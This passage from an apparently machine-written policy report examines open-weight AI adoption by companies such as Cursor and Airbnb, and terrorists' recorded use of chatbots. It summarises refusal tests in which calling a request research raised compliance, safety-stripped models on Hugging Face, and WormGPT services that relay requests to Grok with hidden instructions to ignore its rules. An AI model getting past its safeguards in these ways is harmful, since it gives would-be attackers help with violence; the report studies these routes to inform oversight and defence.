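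Starting from Kimi instead of training its own base model saved Cursor a quarter of the computing. It also spared the company the risk of a failed pretraining run and the time needed to assemble a team that could avoid one. Cursor had its own product within about two months of Moonshot publishing K2.5 in late January. It also didn't need to run all the infrastructure itself. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had used the reinforcement-learning and hosting services of another company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial agreement.

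Cursor also had advantages that few recipients share. Its staff are programmers making a tool for programmers, so they can judge the model's work themselves. A program either passes its tests or fails them, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. The company already had a product to put the model in, and customers who would notice if it got worse. In Horowitz's terms, Composer required money but very little organizational change. A tax office with the same budget would have to create the tests and then persuade its inspectors to work with the resulting model.

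### Dependence on the next model

Cursor's use of Kimi was one of the cases that led two US House committees to investigate American companies' reliance on Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen published a report on the investigation in November 2026. It is useful evidence because three companies handed over documents and described what they run.

Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. As adoption-capacity theory predicts for an early stage, these systems take over parts of existing work, such as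 answering customers, without changing the companies' structure.

Chinese models are also spreading quickly outside these three companies. CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast* (2026) estimates that their share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, and argues that wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Such figures are rough, because nobody can count the copies people run privately. Many of the derived models may have hardly any users.

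The chairmen compare the situation to the spread of Huawei's cheap equipment through American phone networks, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are worse in one respect, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, so that buyers don't know where it came from. The origin of Composer 2, for example, became public only after an outside developer identified it.

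DoorDash's estimates make the comparison with Huawei less convincing. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses to another model almost immediately. Phone companies, by contrast, had to send people to remove Huawei's equipment from their towers. Airbnb's copies of Qwen also run on servers in the United States, out of Alibaba's reach.

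Users depend on someone to publish the next model. The chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, and they warn of stricter licence terms, such as Kimi K3's, for large commercial users. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests, but its model would fall further behind as closed models improved.

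This is less serious if another supplier is available. AI Singapore has built on models from three companies in about two years, which suggests that a capable team can switch. It can reuse its texts and tests with a new base model, but it has to repeat the training, because a LoRA correction fits only the weights it was trained for. But the choice of suppliers has narrowed. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

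The chairmen's recommendations include a national effort to develop American open-weight models, a standard for identifying where a model came from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. An American alternative would give users everywhere another supplier. The ban would reduce the government's exposure to Chinese models, but federal contractors would have to pay more or accept weaker models until a good alternative existed.

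Cursor has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Cursor is unusually well placed to do this because SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of the company in August, giving it a base model within its own group. A ministry that adapted Qwen to its national language has no in-house model to switch to and would have to look for another foreign developer willing to publish its model weights.

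## Violent groups and criminals: what they have done with open models

The evidence on violent groups comes from court files, seized phones and posts on messaging apps. It is less complete than the contracts and announcements that document how companies and ministries adopt models. Most of it so far is of people asking ChatGPT for help. Clear evidence of an attack that relied on an open-weight model is hard to find, and evidence that attackers had fine-tuned one is even harder to find.

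### The recorded cases

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, gives the largest public count of cases in which AI helped somebody plan or prepare terrorism, other extremist violence or mass violence. The organization, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has more than 30 public cases in its incident tracker. They involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, meaning only that people died in attacks whose perpetrators had used AI.

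The release doesn't name the tools or separate open models from closed ones, so we can't determine from its total how many attackers used downloaded weights. A few of the 11 tools may well run on open models, as DeepSeek's popular chatbot does, but someone using that chatbot is using a hosted service rather than downloaded weights.

Accounts of individual cases are more informative. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes three cases from 2025, and DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) adds details of one of them. Broekaert and Clarke's Hudson Institute paper on the Islamic State, *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describes an arrest in Vienna. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Indian investigators' charges over a bombing in Delhi.

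| Date | Place | Reported use of AI | Tool named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Las Vegas | Planning an explosion in which the perpetrator died | None | GNET |
| April 2025 | Vienna | Violent fantasies and questions about explosives | ChatGPT | Broekaert and Clarke |
| May 2025 | Pirkkala, Finland | A manifesto and preparation for a school stabbing | ChatGPT | GNET; DW |
| June 2025 | New York | Help with a bomb thrown onto subway tracks, by the suspect's own account | None | GNET |
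| November 2025 | Delhi | Research on bomb-making | ChatGPT | CSIS |
| February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Violent conversations before a school shooting, which OpenAI had flagged | ChatGPT | Broekaert and Clarke; DW |

ChatGPT is the only tool named in these accounts. Most of the perpetrators and suspects did not belong to a group. The clearest exception is the al-Qaeda-aligned cell in Delhi described in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026).

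It is also unclear how much AI contributed. GNET describes three cases and considers AI's specific effect hard to determine in each. The main accused in Delhi reportedly learned from YouTube as well as ChatGPT. In Vienna, investigators found chat logs but no imminent plot.

The record probably understates the use of open models. OpenAI keeps logs and can flag a conversation, as it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but no company logs what someone does with a model on a private laptop. Court cases also come months or years after the events. Broekaert and Clarke warn that the small number of documented plots reflects what researchers can see, since many foiled plots never become public. Still, police usually seize a suspect's devices after an attack, and an examiner would have a good chance of noticing a downloaded model, which is a file of several gigabytes. If attackers had often used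 such models, examiners should have found a few by now.

### Open models in extremist circles

The best evidence of interest in open models comes from the Islamic State's supporters. Broekaert and Clarke examined the public channels on the group's main server for Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform that users can run themselves. They found that by April 2026 some supporters saw the advantage of running a model locally. One recommended local models because they don't send questions to companies that might report the user "to the feds", but warned that some of these models refuse to answer questions about bombs. Another supporter had used one to write code and was delighted with the result.

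These few messages don't show that anyone used a local model in an attack. The warning about refusals suggests its author knew of unaltered models but perhaps not of the many altered ones already available. However, the two researchers didn't have access to private chats, where people with serious plans would be more likely to talk.

Other supporters seem content to use commercial services rather than get their own copy of a model. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, who study online threats at the US company Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer), found extremists exchanging prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to DW.

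JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, may have gone further by using open-source AI models to help modify its drones. Two researchers suggested this in 2025, based on the drones' new capabilities. That is weak evidence, because a capable hobbyist might achieve the same with software that drone enthusiasts share online, and Broekaert and Clarke think the claim needs more support.

The Islamic State's earlier experiments suggest how adoption might proceed. Supporters usually try a technology before the group's official media endorse it, according to Broekaert and Clarke. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023, and in August 2023 an unofficial outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The bulletin started an argument about whether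 Islam permits such tools, and later videos blurred the presenter's face.

The group's Afghan branch published official guidance on AI in a magazine in June 2025. It called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew that statement as a mistake. The advice was amateurish, and the suggested uses included thinking up ideas for a modest-fashion business. The branch also cautiously recommended Brave's Leo as the most secure option, but Leo is a hosted chatbot, so supporters who followed even this security advice would be relying on a company's servers.

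As adoption-capacity theory predicts, the Islamic State's supporters, like the Chinese military's offices, started by using AI for translation and media work they were already doing. Broekaert and Clarke have seen little evidence that AI has won the group a bigger audience or more recruits. But they describe adoption by violent groups as a curve that begins with clumsy experiments and may rise sharply once the technology improves, so a slow start isn't very reassuring. Drone use followed that curve, although some analysts had dismissed the early warnings. They imagined terrorists trying to copy large American military drones, but the Islamic State adapted small commercial ones.

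Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, may have moved faster. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports interviews with former members, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. She writes that the group integrated AI into combat and everyday operations. These recollections are hard to check, and "AI" can mean anything from a translation app to a targeting aid. But they are first-hand accounts from inside an organized group, which the court cases against individuals can't provide, and they suggest that such groups aren't always slow to change.

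### What a test of single questions can show

Tests can show how a model responds to a terrorist's questions even if no terrorist has asked them. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published results for 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its researchers sent the models almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses and allowed one answer to each. They judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

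The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the material, so counting these responses as refusals would overstate the models' safety. Describing the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A plausible reason may therefore be enough to get the material from an unaltered model.

Third parties had already removed the safeguards from two of the open models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the others, openness did not reliably predict how safely a model behaved. The safest were Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, followed closely by China's MiniMax. The two altered models and two from Mistral were the least safe. Unaltered open models can therefore refuse as reliably as closed ones.

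If the questions were divided equally, each model answered only about 92. Chance alone could then move one model's score by up to ten percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The gap between the altered models and the average is far too large to be due to chance.

Testing a model with single questions understates the help it could give a determined person, who would rephrase a refused question or ask for more detail. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, even though Claude had ranked among the safest models in the July test. That test was also in English only and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse its designers had listed.

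In another way, the test may overstate the danger. Its graders assessed text, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that good answers can still fall well short of producing successful work. A wrong answer can also sound as confident as a right one, and a novice may not discover the error until the attempt fails.

A larger round of the benchmark, published in October, covered more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is sensible for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because one such answer could be enough to cause harm. But it is a crude measure of overall danger, because a model that gave one such answer in hundreds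 of questions failed along with one that answered them all.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on terrorism-related tests before its safety measures were removed and about 3 afterwards, according to *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The 2024 model is small enough to run on a good laptop. A weak model that agrees to everything may still be less useful to an attacker than a strong one that sometimes refuses.

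### Whether an altered model suits terrorists

Sceptics doubt that violent groups will make much use of such models, even if the models comply with harmful requests. CSIS agrees, arguing that many claims about AI and terrorism draw more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Terrorist groups prefer methods that already work because they are short of money and under pressure from the police, and a failed experiment can expose the whole network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Earlier predictions about new technology also give reason for caution. American presidents have warned of cyberattacks by terrorists since at least 2009, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organization.

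Those who disagree with the sceptics accept that terrorists prefer simple tools, but argue that this makes an altered open model more worrying than an exotic weapon. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose work Broekaert and Clarke use, found that violent groups adopt technologies that are easy to get, cheap, portable, easy to hide and simple to use. A small altered model on a laptop meets all these conditions. It costs nothing, works without an internet connection, and involves no account that a company could report or close.

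The reply is convincing about cost and secrecy but less so about reliability, which the sceptics also stress. An attacker can test a gun beforehand but can't easily tell which parts of a small model's technical instructions are wrong, and with explosives a mistake can kill the person making them. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but renting the hardware to run a private copy of one as large as Kimi K3 costs at least $20,000 a month. At present, a violent group can't have a private model that is both cheap and highly capable. This protection weakens as small models improve.

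Many tasks don't need a leading model. A small one can easily translate a leaflet, summarize public information about a building or draft a fundraising appeal. For this work, the main benefit of open weights is secrecy. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who observed that time spent staying hidden leaves less time for planning attacks. A chatbot that nobody monitors would ease that trade-off, so the two researchers think much depends on whether supporters find a private chatbot that works well enough.

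The Islamic State improved its car bombs by trial and error for years, but their quality fell toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had been killed. A model on a hard drive could have kept answering recruits' questions after the engineers died. But much of what the engineers knew was tacit, and the novice trial gives little reason to think that a chatbot could have passed it on.

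Experts also disagree about how much a chatbot's advice helps attackers. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes in DW that a determined person can find most information without AI. He is more worried that chatbots hold a conversation, so that someone who once had a manual now has a "bomb-making coach". Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks that involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful, because success depends on many things besides information. CSIS similarly argues that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot can't remedy.

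CSIS nonetheless expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, which is close to Hadley's view. Both sides expect gradual gains and differ mainly over how alarmed to be. Even a small improvement in frequent, simple attacks could kill many people over time. The habits of typical terrorists are a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a single atypical group could cause one. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, did not prefer simple tools. CSIS notes that most groups have supporters whom they don't want to kill, but a cult or a person who hates society at large may have no such supporters.

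### One altered copy for everyone

Once one person uploads a model altered to remove refusals, any violent group can download it, so a group's own ability to fine-tune matters less than it seems. Free software now automates the alteration, and NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, found more than 6,000 such models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

These altered models make up about 2% of the site's text-generation models, which CSIS counted at 368,944 in May 2026. Most of their users are probably hobbyists, fiction writers and security researchers, and no published count shows how many extremists have downloaded one. Still, the number of altered models on the site shows that they are easy to obtain.

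| Route to a compliant model | Who does the skilled work | What the user still needs | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a small model | The user | Machine-learning skill or suitable software, and a computer with a good graphics card | Nobody, if the work stays on the user's machine |
| Download an altered small model | Whoever published it | A good laptop | The download site |
| Pay for an altered large model | A criminal host | Money and trust in the seller | The seller, payment companies and undercover police |
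| Talk a commercial chatbot round | The chatbot's developer | An account and some persistence | The developer |

The recorded attackers seem to have mainly used the last route. It needs the least preparation and gives access to the most capable models, but it is also the easiest for a company to detect. If developers get better at catching misuse of their closed models, more attackers will have a reason to download an altered open model instead.

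Criminals have been selling access to chatbots that comply with criminal requests since at least 2023. That year, a seller on a hacking forum offered subscriptions to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scams and malware, and said it was built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two later services of the same name. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, and the other sent customers' requests to xAI's commercial Grok with hidden instructions to ignore Grok's rules. So a reseller doesn't always need open weights, let alone fine-tuning, and customers can't easily check which model they are paying for.

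Open weights make a criminal AI service harder to shut down. xAI can cut off a reseller that misuses Grok, but a service that runs its own copy of Mixtral needs only its own machines or a company willing to rent it some. Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would be a much better basis for a criminal service than the models behind WormGPT.

Fraudsters and extortionists are the obvious customers for criminals who host models. CSIS notes that terrorist organizations have often borrowed methods from organized crime, and expects them to use AI to raise money through fraud. A terrorist might therefore buy access from a criminal host. But many sellers would probably rather avoid terrorists, since a mass killing brings far more police attention than a phishing campaign.

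A violent group is therefore more likely to choose the small altered model. It needs almost no organization to get the model, though it still needs organization to carry out an attack.

Public sites distribute most altered models, so some control over distribution is still possible. Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers test for terrorist misuse before release and that governments track the circulation of altered versions, but it does not want a ban on open models. If a site removed altered models, experienced users would find them elsewhere, but a teenager in a hurry might give up or search in places where the police are watching. Even that small obstacle could help, since many of the recorded attackers were young and worked alone.

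### A forecast of the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) make nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and try to work out what led to it.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a major event would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Tech Against Terrorism's tracker records more than 70 deaths across more than 30 cases, an average of roughly two per case, so most of the recorded attacks must have been far smaller.

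The threshold specifies the amount of damage but does not define "AI-enabled". The man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire had earlier used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities, according to DW. The fire caused far more than $1 billion in damage, but the images did not help start it. Someone judging the predictions later would need evidence that the attackers could not have done as much without the model. The tracker's cases also leave this question of uplift unanswered.

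Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This seems plausible, but it would be hard to refute. It rules out only closed models with good safeguards, and if one of those were used in an attack, many people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. The prediction also leaves open which of the two possibilities is more likely.

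The cases so far suggest that attackers use closed models, but these were mostly simple attacks in which the perpetrator asked a chatbot some questions. A biological or large cyber attack would require much longer work with the model, on subjects that developers monitor closely. Attackers would then have a stronger reason to run an open-weight model themselves, but also a greater need for the expensive hardware that the best models require. A well-funded group would be the most likely to get that hardware and run such a model.

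Casper hopes the paper will help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, speed up an informed discussion of how to prevent the next one. For that discussion, investigators would need to publish which model the attackers used, whether they ran it themselves, and who had altered it.
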